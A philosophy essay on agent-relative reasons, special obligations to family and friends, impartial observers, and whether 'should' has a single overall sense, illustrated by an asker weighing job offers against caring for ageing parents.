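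*Advice versus choice* (Dana and Cain, 2015), a review of this kind of research, describes a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which people took fewer risks for others than for themselves, mainly when the others could lose something. One explanation is that people blame an adviser more for a loss than they credit one for a gain. Advisers are bolder where people admire risk-taking, as in asking someone on a date. Dana and Cain suggest that it might be better to ask an adviser "What would you do?" than "What should I do?" This could get a franker answer from an adviser worried about blame. But an adviser who would hate living abroad might honestly say "I'd stay", even if the asker would love it there.

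## Loyalty to family and other reasons that belong to one person

Someone who would be better off abroad may still stay home and explain, "They are my parents." That reason is agent-relative. Nagel identified such reasons by their form, but Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), looked at the aims of people who accept a moral theory. They all have the same aims if the theory is agent-neutral, but their aims can differ if it is agent-relative. Two parents who want every child to eat share an aim, but if each wants to feed their own child, their aims may conflict when there is only enough food for one.

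Promises show what this difference means in practice. Suppose I have promised to help Tom move house on Saturday. Ruth and Omar have each promised to visit someone in hospital that day, but their car has broken down, and they can get there only if I drive them. I can keep my promise, or I can break it so that two other people keep theirs. If the three promises matter equally, the answer depends on which of these principles holds for every person *p*:

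- *p* should do whatever will lead people to keep the most promises.
- *p* should keep *p*'s own promises.

The principle about people in general is agent-neutral, and it implies that I should drive Ruth and Omar, because two kept promises are better than one. The principle about *p*'s own promises implies that I should help Tom. I can still be sorry that Ruth and Omar will disappoint people, but their promises aren't mine to keep.

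Suppose that breaking my promise to Tom would let me keep two of my other promises next week. The principle "*p* should keep as many of *p*'s own promises as possible" is agent-relative, but it implies that I should break my promise to him. Anyone who thinks breaking it would be wrong here too has to tie the reason to a time as well as a person, so that it concerns the promise I can keep or break now.

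The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone can prevent five murders by committing one. On an agent-neutral theory, five murders are worse than one, and it makes no difference in itself who commits them. Many people think it matters a great deal that *I* would be the murderer.

Loyalty to family has the same structure. Suppose that taking the relief post would free several aid workers to go home and look after their own parents. This is a reason for the asker to leave if the aim is for as many parents as possible to have their children's care, but not if each person should look after their own parents. Philosophers call duties to relatives, friends and people to whom one has made promises *special obligations*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that critics of consequentialism often appeal to these duties, arguing that a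 theory that judges acts by their results can't accommodate agent-relative reasons.

The form of these principles doesn't prevent an impartial judge from endorsing them. Firth's observer can't favour a woman because she is *his* mother, but the principle that all people should look after their own parents doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Even a judge without parents could approve of everyone following it, though it is harder to say whether he would.

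### Where impartiality belongs

In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker distinguishes three things people call impartiality: applying moral rules impartially, letting impartial benevolence guide each decision, and assessing the rules impartially. Someone can accept one of these and reject another.

People can apply a rule impartially even if the rule favours family. Hooker's example is a rule that people should spend their own time and money on friends and family rather than strangers when the benefit would be about the same size. Applying a rule impartially means paying attention only to the distinctions the rule draws. Hooker imagines Ivan, who has to reward people in proportion to their contribution to a project. Ivan ranks physical strength above planning because he likes strong people, so he is partial in applying the rule, even though his ranking is a reasonable reading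 of "contribution". An adviser who tells every asker to put their own parents first is impartial in applying that rule, but he would be partial if he excused the askers he found charming.

Someone who let impartial benevolence guide every decision would give a benefit to a stranger the same weight as an equal benefit to their own mother. Hooker points out that such a person would give away most of their money, donate both kidneys and their heart if this saved three people, and divert an employer's funds to Oxfam if they could get away with it. He thinks this kind of benevolence is appropriate for people in certain official roles, such as the head of the UN's food programme, but that even they may not commit fraud or murder to do more good overall.

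Hooker thinks people may, and often should, favour those close to them in private life. Personal relationships are a central part of a good life, and strict impartiality could destroy them. Someone who spent every free evening raising money for the very poor might do more good each evening than by seeing friends, but could end up with no friends. Partiality is also so deeply rooted in human nature that each new generation would have to suppress it again, which would be a great burden.

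He also thinks it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when one could give a stranger an extra decade. He sees a large grey area between cases like this and cases where the benefits are nearly equal. He agrees with the philosopher John Cottingham that the duty to favour one's family covers only one's own resources. A judge who favours her cousin in a ruling, for example, is giving away something that isn't hers.

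An impartial assessor chooses rules without giving extra weight to benefits for himself or his own group, but the rules he chooses may leave plenty of room for partiality. Suppose a town has 100 pairs of ageing parents, and in ten of these families a child could raise total welfare by 5 by leaving. If everyone accepts that children should leave whenever this does more good, the ten departures add 50, but all 100 pairs worry that their own children may go. If the worry lowers each pair's welfare by 1, the loss of 100 outweighs the gain, and the town would do better with a rule that children should stay unless leaving would do enormous good. If the worry lowered each pair's welfare by only 0.3, the loss would be 30, and the rule of leaving would be better.

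Like Brandt's moral code, such a rule can require the asker to stay even though leaving would do more good. An observer who cares only about total welfare will wonder why anyone should follow the rule in that case. Hooker answers by comparing whole theories. If two theories fit our considered beliefs about moral rules equally well, he thinks the better one is the one that can also justify those rules impartially. This is a good reason to prefer his approach to a theory that merely lists duties to family, but it won't persuade someone who doubts our beliefs about family.

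Cottingham worries that impartiality in choosing rules will carry over into daily life. Hooker replies that people who neglect their families for strangers "can hardly be said to be teeming in the streets".

Hooker also shows that ignoring one's own connections isn't enough. An assessor might judge rules by how well they serve the best songwriters, without being a songwriter or knowing any. He would have no personal stake, but few people would accept his rules. Counting everyone's benefits equally avoids this, but Hooker concedes that impartiality alone can't decide between maximizing total benefit and giving priority to people who are worse off. For the asker, that priority could favour either the parents or the strangers, depending on whose lives are harder.

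### Ranking outcomes and approving of acts

The philosopher Paul Hurley, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, thinks that ranking outcomes and approving of acts call for different kinds of impartiality. Impersonal concern suits judging which outcome is better, but judging whether an act is right also involves the claims that particular people have on one another.

In the family case, Campbell's benevolent observer, who adds up gains and losses, ranks the relief post (+5) above staying (0) and the post abroad (−1). He counts the parents' loss of 8 in full, but no more than he would if they were someone else's parents.

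An observer who judges acts can accept this ranking and still approve of staying. He may hope that someone else takes the relief post, just as I can hope that Ruth and Omar find another driver. Hume and Adam Smith both thought that people judging from a shared or impartial point of view approve of special care for family. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observed that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than cousins, and cousins more than strangers, and that "our common measures of duty" follow the same order. He added that we blame both a person who cares about nobody outside the family and one who would put a mere acquaintance's interests before the family's. A spectator can be shocked by a son's coldness towards his father without loving the father himself. Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a man who felt no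 more for the death of his own father or son than for anyone else's would seem "neither a good son nor a good father".

An observer could disapprove of coldness without approving of staying, since the asker could leave with great sorrow. The verdict depends on how much special care the observer approves of. With the original numbers, any weight above 1.625 on the parents' losses favours staying. If the relief post did ten times as much good for strangers (+200), the weight would have to be above 24. An observer who approves of moderate partiality would therefore want the asker to stay in the original case and leave in the altered one. Even the original case may fall in Hooker's grey area, because the strangers gain two and a half times what the parents lose.

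The observer's approval may also depend on why grown children owe their parents anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories. If the duty is to repay a debt, the parents' needs don't affect how much is due, and the asker might take the post abroad and send money home. If it is like a duty to friends, it depends on how close the asker and the parents are now. Simon Keller objects that this makes the duty too easy to escape, because drifting apart from your parents doesn't excuse neglecting them. If the duty is to show gratitude for years of care, it has no precise terms, so the asker may have some freedom in how to fulfil it.

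The observer may also approve of partiality without requiring it. Lange's example is bringing a long-term friend two units of happiness when one could have brought a stranger five. If the observer only permits staying, the asker may stay or take the relief post. If he considers care for parents a duty that comes before helping strangers, the asker must stay unless the strangers' need is great enough. A permission to favour oneself might excuse the asker from a hard life of relief work, but it wouldn't justify taking the post abroad, because the parents depend on the asker and have a stronger claim than strangers.

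An impartial observer would also have to consider who might object to such a duty. The asker could say that nobody chooses their parents, so it is unfair to burden someone so heavily for being their child. Lange calls this the voluntarist objection. A childless neighbour who is as frail as the parents could object that people with devoted children already have an advantage and that the duty gives them another. Robert Goodin offers one response to the neighbour. He thinks of special obligations as general duties that society has divided up. *The Special Obligations Objection* applies his idea to children. All children need care, and assigning each child to particular adults is the best way to provide it, but everyone else must still help orphans and children whose parents abuse them. On this view, the asker would have a special duty to the parents, and the town would have a duty to the neighbour.

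### Godwin's fire

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin gave the best-known argument against special duties to family. He imagined a burning building from which a rescuer can save only one person, either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Fénelon is about to write his *Telemachus*, which Godwin thought would free thousands of readers from error and vice, and those readers would in turn benefit others. Godwin concluded that the rescuer should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's wife, mother or benefactor. He asked what "magic" there was in the pronoun "my" that could overturn the truth.

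Godwin's argument works well against someone who can only say "because she's mine". But a defender of family loyalty can leave out the pronoun and say that sons should rescue their mothers. An impartial observer could agree that the world would be better off with Fénelon alive and still be appalled by a son who saved him instead of his mother.

Godwin could ask why being someone's son should matter apart from the good it leads to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers don't agree on an answer. Some, such as Niko Kolodny, think that a personal relationship has value in itself and gives the people in it special reasons. Bernard Williams thought that some projects and attachments are so central to who a person is that, without them, the person would have no reason to go on living, let alone to be moral. Keller thinks the reason to help someone comes from facts about that person,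 and the relationship only makes it a reason for *you*. On his view, the mother's terror in the burning room is the reason to save her, and their relationship makes it a reason for her son in particular.

Keller's view seems closest to how people think in an emergency, but it doesn't fully answer Godwin. The archbishop may be terrified too, and his terror gives any rescuer a reason to help. Keller needs the son's relationship with his mother to make her terror a stronger reason for him to help, and Godwin wanted to know why it should.

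Williams also objected to asking for a justification at all. He considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks that she is his wife *and* that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably have hoped that the thought that she was his wife would be enough to move him.

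The objection applies to both Hooker's rule and Godwin's calculation if the rescuer is supposed to think about either during the fire, but an impartial standard can imply that he shouldn't. *The Special Obligations Objection* makes this point about a parent who can save either their own child or five others. According to utilitarianism, saving the five is right, but it is also best for parents to love their children so much that they would save their own. Parfit called the resulting act "blameless wrongdoing". Some parents will find this hard to accept because they don't think saving their child would be wrong at all.

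Williams's complaint is weaker in the asker's case. A man in a fire has seconds to act, but the asker has time to think about the two offers and has already had the extra thought by asking "What should I do?"

### Should the observer be loyal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia presents a dilemma about whether the ideal observer should be loyal to her country. If she is, people from other countries have little reason to follow her example. If she has no loyalties, it isn't clear how she can be an example to anyone, since real people have attachments.

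The same problem arises with loyalty to family. An observer loyal to the asker's parents would probably tell the asker to stay, while one loyal to a family in the disaster area would say to go. Neither would be impartial, but an observer with no loyalties might not see why the asker is torn.

The best reply is that the observer can approve of loyalty without being loyal to anyone. People do this all the time. Someone without children can admire a devoted father and think badly of a neglectful one, and a reader can want a character in a novel to stand by her sister. Critics who find Firth's observer too cold may doubt that he could do this, but Smith's spectator is an ordinary person who has no connection with the family.

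This solution leaves open how much loyalty the observer approves of. Two disinterested observers could disagree about whether to count the parents' losses at one and a half times their size, which favours the relief post, or at twice their size, which favours staying. *The Special Obligations Objection* treats this as a weakness of any moderate partiality. If parents may save their own child rather than five others, but not rather than a billion, there must be a number at which this stops being permissible, and any particular number seems arbitrary. The objection isn't decisive, because many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. There is no exact age at which a child becomes an adult, but a five-year-old is clearly a child. However, the vagueness means that the impartial-observer standard may give no single correct answer to someone whose case is near the boundary.

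### The idealized self and conflicting loyalties

A devoted child's idealized self keeps the child's attachments, so it already accepts that family matters. The idealized-self standard also fits Williams's view that a person's deepest attachments give them a reason to live.

The idealized-self standard has more trouble with askers who don't care about their family. If someone has drifted away from their parents and would still feel little for them with full information, the standard gives the parents' needs little weight. Keller's objection to treating parents like friends therefore applies here. Most people would say that an indifferent son has failed in a duty, even if his idealized self is equally indifferent.

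The idealized-self standard can also support incompatible actions when people love different people. Suppose a hospital has one place left on a drug trial, and two mothers each ask, "Should I do everything I can to get it for my son?" Each mother's idealized self would probably say yes. These answers don't contradict each other, any more than telling both players in a tennis match to try to win. But only one boy can have the place, and the standard provides no way to decide which. The impartial observer can consider who needs the drug more. He might also approve of both mothers asking for the place while wanting the doctor to ignore their pleas.

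Parfit found a worse problem, which *The Special Obligations Objection* calls the Parent's Dilemma. Both parents do what is best for their own child, and both children end up worse off. Suppose you and I each have one child. Without communicating, each of us must either help our own child a little or enable the other parent to help theirs more. In made-up numbers, helping one's own child is worth 1 to that child, and enabling the other parent is worth 3 to the other child.

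| | You help your child | You help mine |
|---|---|---|
| **I help my child** | Mine 1, yours 1 | Mine 4, yours 0 |
| **I help yours** | Mine 0, yours 4 | Mine 3, yours 3 |

Whatever you do, my child gets 1 more if I help my own, and the same is true for you. If we both help our own, each child gets 1, when each could have had 3. Full information doesn't change this, because we both already know the numbers.

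A defender could reply that this happens only if the parents are strongly partial. If I cared about your child more than a third as much as I care about mine, a gain of 3 to your child would matter more to me than a gain of 1 to my own, so I would rather help yours. Many parents probably care that much about a friend's child, though not about a stranger's. Parfit also noted that partial parents could make an exception to their partiality in such cases when they expect enough others to cooperate. But the idealized self of a parent who doesn't care about your child has no reason of its own to make this exception.

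The idealized self may also endorse favours that most people would condemn. Suppose an official can give a public contract to his nephew or to a better-qualified stranger. If he loves his nephew and cares little about fairness, his idealized self might want the nephew to have it. Cottingham's principle explains why this favour would be wrong, since the contract belongs to the public and the official only holds it in trust. But an idealized self, however well informed, need not accept that principle.

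Covering up a crime is harder to judge. Lambert (2017), in *Impartiality, Close Friendships and the Confucian Tradition*, retells the story of Hank, who was close to bankruptcy and told his best friend Barry that he would burn down his shop for the insurance. The fire spread and destroyed most of the commercial centre of their small town. At Hank's trial, the jury was leaning toward acquittal, and Barry had to decide whether to testify. An impartial observer who thought about the ruined shopkeepers would probably want him to testify, but if Barry cares more about Hank than about anyone else, his idealized self might want him to stay silent.

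Some people would approve of his silence. The novelist E. M. Forster hoped he would have the courage to betray his country rather than his friend if he had to choose. In the *Analects*, a local ruler praises a son who testified that his father had stolen a sheep, and Confucius answers that among his own people, upright fathers and sons cover for each other.

Defenders of the idealized self can reply that Barry's idealized self would know exactly what each shopkeeper had lost and would imagine it vividly, which might change his mind. Barry may also have friends among the shopkeepers, and his idealized self keeps those attachments. But Lambert suggests moving the story to a large city, where most of the victims are strangers, and the appeal to friendship is then much weaker. Defenders could also limit the standard to what is good for Barry, but then, as with the car seller, it no longer settles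 what he should do.

Cottingham's principle is also less clear here than in the contract case. The court has a claim to the truth about the fire, but Hank told Barry his plan in confidence. Someone who thinks Barry should testify has to explain why the court's claim is stronger. The most natural reason is the harm to the other people in the town, and an impartial observer would give that harm its full weight.

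### What people think about loyalty

Firth's theory relies on ordinary human psychology, so research on how people judge someone who puts a stranger before a relative bears on it. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) gave American adults short stories about people who helped others. In one, John helps a new neighbour carry her furniture. The neighbour is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't spoken to in years. In other versions, the stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and John helps only one. Participants rated how morally good he was, on a scale from 1 to 7 in the first study (209 participants) and from 1 to 5 in the second (193 participants).

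| Who needed help | Study | Helped the stranger | Helped the relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one person | 1 | 6.27 | 6.07 |
| Only one person | 2 | 4.24 | 4.02 |
| Both | 1 | 4.91 | 5.35 |
| Both | 2 | 3.07 | 3.38 |

When only one person needed help, participants thought slightly better of those who helped a stranger than of those who helped a relative, presumably because nobody is obliged to help a stranger with furniture. When both needed help, participants thought better of those who chose the relative. A third study, with 304 participants, replicated the second result but not the first. It also included versions in which John stays in his flat and plays video games. Participants judged him more harshly for ignoring his cousin than for ignoring a stranger, and more harshly for ignoring his cousin to play games than for ignoring her to help someone else.

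In a fourth study, McManus and colleagues found that these judgments depended on whether people thought the helper had fulfilled or violated an obligation. In a fifth, the helpers had roles that called for impartiality, such as that of a professor with new students, and the pattern reversed, with participants thinking better of those who helped a stranger instead of a relative. This agrees with Hooker and Cottingham, who accept partiality with one's own time but not in an official role.

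The participants had no stake in John's family, so their reactions are some evidence that disinterested people approve of loyalty. The evidence is limited because the differences were less than half a point. Also, the stranger needed help no more than the cousin did, whereas in the running case the strangers would gain much more than the parents would lose. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017) used life-or-death stories as well as everyday ones. In three of the four studies, participants rated an impartial person as less morally good than a partial one.

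Concern for strangers need not reduce concern for family. *Impartial beneficence predicts greater and more uniform concern* (2025) found that people committed to helping everyone impartially cared much more than average about distant people and still cared a great deal about those close to them. An asker who takes the relief post may therefore love the parents as much as one who stays. Attitudes to distance may also change as people grow up. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, asked 406 American adults and children aged five to nine whether strangers had to help one another. Younger children were more likely to say they did, and they gave less weight to how far apart the strangers were.

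In other studies, people considered what they would do if someone close to them committed a crime, as Hank did. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies with 2,847 participants, in which people consistently expected to protect someone close to them, especially after serious theft or sexual harassment. Persaud's *Am I my brother's keeper* describes experiments by Lee and Holyoak in which people favoured a family member even when this conflicted with their civic duty to report a crime. All these results concern hypothetical cases, and people might behave differently if a police officer came to the door.

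The effect also depends on how people think about the case. According to SPSP's *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, a summary of Weidman and colleagues' research, participants were more likely to tell the truth about a friend if they thought about themselves in the third person, as some participants did in Grossmann and Kross's experiments. This distance moved them toward the answer an impartial observer would probably give. That doesn't show the answer was correct, because distance may also weaken people's sense of what they owe a friend.

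Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, ran four studies with 2,688 people in the United States and Japan. The Japanese participants protected their relatives and friends less than the Americans did, though one might expect the opposite in a more collectivist society. This gives limited support to Brandt's doubt that all ideal observers would agree, because the participants were thinking about people they were close to, and two disinterested judges from the same two countries might agree.

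In *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love*, Soter, Berg and colleagues (2021) compared what people would do for someone close to them with what they thought was morally right. They found that people would protect those they love more than they think they should. This is awkward for the idealized-self standard. If Barry would lie for Hank but believes he shouldn't, his idealized self keeps both his loyalty and his wish to do right. Knowing more about the fire might strengthen one, but if both survived, the correct answer would depend on which he cared about more.

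## Whether "should" asks one question or several

Barry might say that he shouldn't lie in court, but that as Hank's friend he should. He seems to be describing a conflict rather than contradicting himself, which suggests that "should" can have a different meaning in each half of the sentence. Anyone who distinguishes moral questions from prudential ones assumes something similar. Philosophers disagree about whether "should" also has a further sense, which concerns what Barry should do once he has taken everything into account.

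### How context supplies a ranking

The standard account in linguistics comes from Angelika Kratzer, who developed it from the late 1970s. On her account "should" has a single meaning with two gaps in it:

1. The context supplies the possibilities under consideration. In the running example, the asker can take the post abroad, take the relief post or stay at home.
2. The context also supplies a measure that ranks these possibilities.
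3. "You should do *A*" is true if you do *A* in every possibility at the top of the ranking.

The measure need not have anything to do with value. In "The bus should be here by now", it is how closely each possibility fits the normal course of events. When the asker says "Should I take the job?" about the post abroad, at least three measures would make sense. With the made-up numbers, they give these results:

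| What the measure ranks by | Order of the options | Should the asker take the post abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Morality, taken here as total welfare | Relief post (+5), stay (0), post abroad (−1) | No |
| The asker's own good | Post abroad (+10), stay (0), relief post (−4) | Yes |
| The asker's aim of seeing the parents every week | Stay, then the two posts equally | No |

All three answers can be true together, because each is about a different ranking. The asker can choose one by adding "morally", "for my own sake" or "if I want to see my parents every week". People often add nothing, so the listener has to infer the ranking from the conversation. A recruiter would probably think the question is about the asker's career, while a sister might think it is about the family. A listener who guesses wrong may give an answer that is true, but about a ranking the asker didn't mean.

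Baker (2018), in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, gives some evidence for this kind of account. People say that Richard Nixon "ought to have burned the tapes" that exposed his part in Watergate, and can still believe that he ought to have confessed. They are ranking his options by self-interest in the first case and by morality in the second. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that "ought" has only one sense, which implies that these people contradict themselves. She argued that if "ought" were relative to a measure, "Alfred ought to go" would be as incomplete as "Alfred is taller", and it plainly isn't. Baker replies that people have no reliable intuitions about the hidden structure of what they say. This seems right, since "It's raining" doesn't sound incomplete either, even though it is true only of some place.

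Harman (2021), in *There Is No Moral Ought and No Prudential Ought*, also denies that there is a distinctively moral "ought". If she is right, an adviser can still sort the asker's reasons into moral and prudential ones, but has no separate moral and prudential verdicts to report.

Kratzer's account doesn't settle whether there is an overall "should", meant to determine what to do after every kind of reason has been counted. Philosophers often call this "ought *simpliciter*". Brown (2023) points out in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter* that its defenders can agree that it needs a ranking like any other "should". They claim that one ranking has an authority over decisions that the others lack.

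### Arguments against an overall should

Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*, uses Plato's story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges can kill the king without being caught and take his throne. Suppose that he would be better off as king. Then he should kill the king for his own sake, and morally he should not. Copp argues that nothing can settle what he should do overall:

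1. To settle the matter, some standard *S* would have to be more important than morality, self-interest and every other standard.
2. A claim about importance is always made by some standard, *R*.
3. If *R* is *S* itself, *S* merely endorses itself. Morality and self-interest can do that too, since morality is morally the most important standard.
4. If *R* is a different standard, it can establish the supremacy of *S* only if *R* is more important still. But then *S* isn't supreme, and *R* needs a further standard to support it.
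5. So no standard is supreme.

*Just Plain "Ought"* (McLeod 2001) challenges this argument and defends an "ought" that isn't tied to any particular framework. One of McLeod's replies is that the authority of *S* might be a basic fact that nothing else explains. Baker rejects an overall should, but he agrees that Copp was wrong to assume its authority must come from some standard's assessment. Many philosophers already accept basic facts about reasons and could accept one more without much difficulty. It would be harder to accept for those who hope to explain all such facts in other terms.

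Baker's own argument doesn't ask where the authority comes from. He asks what the word means.

1. Gyges is in difficulty because he already has two conflicting verdicts. A third helps only if it has something that the other two lack.
2. Philosophers say that it "trumps" or "overrides" them, or that it has more "authority". These are metaphors from card games and politics, so they need an explanation.
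3. If they mean that Gyges *should* follow the overall verdict, we can ask which "should" this is. For his own sake, he should still follow self-interest.
4. If they mean that the overall verdict is the one that will move him to act, a strong enough desire would do just as well.
5. So the explanation is either circular or about something else.

One solution Baker considers is that moral and prudential reasons are parts of a single pool. The overall "should" would then be based on the whole pool, and the moral "should" on only part of it. But if reasons of etiquette are outside the pool, the theory hasn't explained why an overall verdict takes priority over a rule about replying to invitations, because that rule isn't based on part of the pool. If they are inside because etiquette is a social code, the rules of the Mafia belong there too. A gangster would then have a real reason to torture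 an informer, namely that it would warn other informers, even if he had come to hate the Mafia.

Tiffany (2007), in *Deflationary Normative Pluralism*, starts from the variety of reasons people give, including morality, desires, laws, manners and beauty. People combine these reasons differently, and how they do so is a psychological question. Tiffany thinks the question of how they *should* combine them can be answered only from a particular standpoint, and he sees no neutral reason to prefer one standpoint to the others. A person can still take sides, which he compares to supporting an ice hockey team without believing that a deep truth about the universe favours it.

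Brown answers that reasons can come from different sources and still count in the same way. For example, a duty to one's mother and a duty to help strangers may have nothing deeper in common than being moral reasons, yet people weigh them against each other.

Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, argues that Tiffany lets in too many standpoints, because every standard has an opposite, such as rudeness for etiquette or self-destruction for prudence. If all of them give reasons equally, every option has unlimited reasons for and against it, and no reason can make a difference. If only the standpoints a person supports give that person reasons, the theory is a form of subjectivism, because the person's attitudes determine which reasons they have. This second version is close to the idealized-self standard but doesn't require the person to be well informed.

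Copp avoids this by counting only standards that help people deal with a general human problem. Morality, for instance, helps them live together. Case asks what makes something a problem of this kind. If a problem is whatever makes most people anxious, it is unclear why anxiety would determine which standards matter. If a problem is whatever people *should* solve, Copp has to say which "should" he means.

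### Reasons that people seem able to compare

The main argument in favour of an overall should comes from what people do when they deliberate. Brown, drawing on work by Tristram McPherson, develops it roughly as follows:

1. Gyges must either kill the king or leave him alone, so he has to decide.
2. In deliberating, he isn't just waiting to see which desire wins. He is trying to choose in a way that isn't arbitrary.
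3. The judgment that he morally should spare the king doesn't complete this task, and neither does the judgment that he would be better off killing him. He can accept both and still be undecided.
4. The judgment that completes it is about what he should do overall. To make that judgment and have no intention of acting on it would be incoherent.

This gives Brown an answer to Baker's demand for an explanation without metaphors. The overall "should" is special because people use it to move from deliberation to a decision. The moral "should" has a more limited use, which is to pick out what Gyges should do overall *if only moral considerations were in play*. Gyges therefore has one question to answer using two sets of considerations, rather than two rival commands and a third that must somehow outrank them.

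Brown also thinks the gangster case is manageable, since some conventions may give people reasons while others give none. We can describe what a code of manliness "requires", just as we can describe what utilitarianism requires, without believing that anyone has a reason to comply.

I think this shows that the idea of an overall should makes sense, but not that there is always a fact about what a person should do overall. Similarly, the idea of a winning strategy makes sense even though some games don't have one. Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl takes this position in a 2022 book. Hambly (2024) writes in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason* that Sagdahl regards the overall should as "coherent but empty".

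Sagdahl builds on Sidgwick's dualism. A person can consider an option as the individual whose life it will affect, or as one member of a much larger whole. She thinks the facts behind these two points of view give people two sets of reasons, and that no reason in one set is stronger than, weaker than or equal in strength to any reason in the other.

Hambly asks why there should be only two sets of reasons that can't be compared with each other. The asker is also a member of a family, a nation and a species. If belonging to a family gave the asker another such set, "What should I do?" would need a separate verdict for family. Sagdahl tentatively relies on a Kantian argument that people are essentially rational agents, and essentially particular ones, but not essentially members of a nation. Hambly finds that argument incomplete because it doesn't show why a rational agent must value her own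 agency separately from everyone else's.

Another difficulty is that people do seem to compare the two sets. In a case that Hambly adapts from Roger Crisp, you must go through one of two doors. Behind door A you will feel a slight twinge in your leg. Behind door B you will feel nothing, but a stranger out of sight will get an agonising electric shock. It seems inadequate to say only that you should take door A morally and door B for your own sake. Most people would add that you should just take door A.

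Sagdahl replies that door B may not be better for you, because people willing to let others suffer for such small gains tend to have worse lives. Morality and prudence would then agree, and she allows that when every relevant standpoint agrees, there is something one should do "all things considered". She also argues that someone for whom door B was better would have to feel no guilt, have no interest in love or virtue, and run almost no risk of punishment. Such a person is so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our reactions to the case.

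Hambly notes that the first reply depends on a theory of well-being. The reply is weak if only pleasure matters and the choice will never be discovered. He also suspects that the second reply proves too much, since Sagdahl holds that this strange person has sufficient reason to take door A. If our reactions to the scenario are unreliable, they may not support her verdict either. The argument also holds when the personal sacrifice is larger. Sagdahl thinks either choice may be rationally acceptable for someone who must pay $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die. Case asks whether she would say the same about $3,000.

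In Case's own argument, Gyges has a third option. The king is about to abdicate, and the Lydians will choose his successor in a magic contest, which Gyges can win fairly with his ring. Winning would be as good for him as seizing the throne by murder, and morally as good as remaining a shepherd. Surely he should enter the contest. But morality alone doesn't favour the contest over remaining a shepherd, and self-interest alone doesn't favour it over murder. Case concludes that the "should" in this verdict combines morality and self-interest.

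An opponent could say that it is morally bad to throw away one's own happiness for nothing, so morality does favour the contest over herding sheep. Case answers that the verdict seems just as clear if we call the two standards *X* and *Y* and know nothing about their content. Copp might accept the verdict anyway, since he allowed in a footnote that an option can be "best, period" when all the special kinds of reason favour it. The contest is at least as good as its rivals in every respect, so Gyges can choose it without weighing morality against self-interest. We therefore learn less about real conflicts from Case's example than from the two doors.

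### Parfit on sufficient reasons

People can compare reasons of different kinds without thinking that one kind always outweighs the other. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit held that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for ourselves or people close to us, we often have sufficient reason to do either. A reason is sufficient if no stronger reason opposes it, and decisive if it is strong enough to rule out the alternatives.

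According to Hambly, Parfit thought we can compare personal and impartial reasons from the point of view we actually have, and rejected the claim that this would take a third, neutral one. Imagining that everyone involved is a stranger may help us notice some reasons, and remembering that one of them is our mother may help us notice others. All these reasons exist whichever way we look at the case, so we can then ask how strong they are.

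These comparisons are often imprecise. Parfit (2017) says that two different things can be "imprecisely equally good", and can remain so after one of them becomes better. Suppose the reasons for staying with the parents are about as strong as the reasons for taking the relief post, and the relief organisation then finds slightly better equipment, so that the strangers would gain 21 instead of 20. On Parfit's view, the asker could still choose either option. If the reasons had been exactly equal, even this small improvement would mean that the asker had to go, which seems wrong. But if the relief post did ten times as much good, the reasons for taking it might become decisive.

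Case discusses a more sweeping view than Parfit's, on which either choice is acceptable whenever two kinds of reason conflict. Dale Dorsey, who defends an overall "should", objects to this view that nobody has explained why so many different conflicts should all be ties. Morality counts much more heavily against murder than against a small lie, so it would be surprising if self-interest balanced it equally well in both cases. Parfit can say that the reasons are roughly balanced in some conflicts and clearly unequal in others, such as the choice between the two doors.

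His view is harder to apply because he gives no formula for when a reason becomes decisive. But any exact threshold would seem as arbitrary here as it did for parents who save their own child.

### One verdict, several labelled verdicts or a set

These views disagree about what a correct answer to "What should I do?" looks like. The examples below use the case of the asker with the two offers. The moral verdict again assumes that morality ranks options by total welfare, and the first and last rows assume that the parents' claims are strong.

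| View | A correct answer gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One option is best overall | One verdict | "Stay." |
| There is no overall should | A labelled verdict for each kind of "should" | "For your own sake, take the post abroad. Morally, take the relief post." |
| There is often sufficient reason to act either way | The options that remain open | "Stay or take the relief post, but not the post abroad." |

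An adviser can make a different mistake in each case. If one option is best overall, an adviser who gives the labelled verdicts may be right about both and still not have answered the question. If there is no overall should, "You should stay" has no definite content until the context supplies a label. If two options are open, an adviser who says that the asker *must* stay is mistaken, even though staying is permissible. Someone who believes in an overall should can also think that more than one option is open. Brown accepts that this can happen when the reasons are tied or impossible to rank. The options need only be permissible overall, so one of them may be morally wrong but supported by sufficient reasons of another kind.

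The choice between these views also affects whether one standard must be chosen over the other. With labelled verdicts, both could be kept, each for its own kind of question. A single verdict requires a decision about whose weighing of the reasons counts. It might be that of the asker's own informed self or that of the fully rational selves that Michael Smith expected to converge, and the callous car seller could get a different answer from each.

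Thomson thought that an ordinary person who asks what he ought to do would be dissatisfied with separate answers for different senses of "ought". In her example, Alfred is ill, and only a foul-tasting medicine will cure him. He asks whether he really ought to take it. We could tell him that in one sense he ought not to, because it would be unpleasant, and that in another sense he ought to, because it would be good for him. Alfred would probably still ask, "But ought I take it?"

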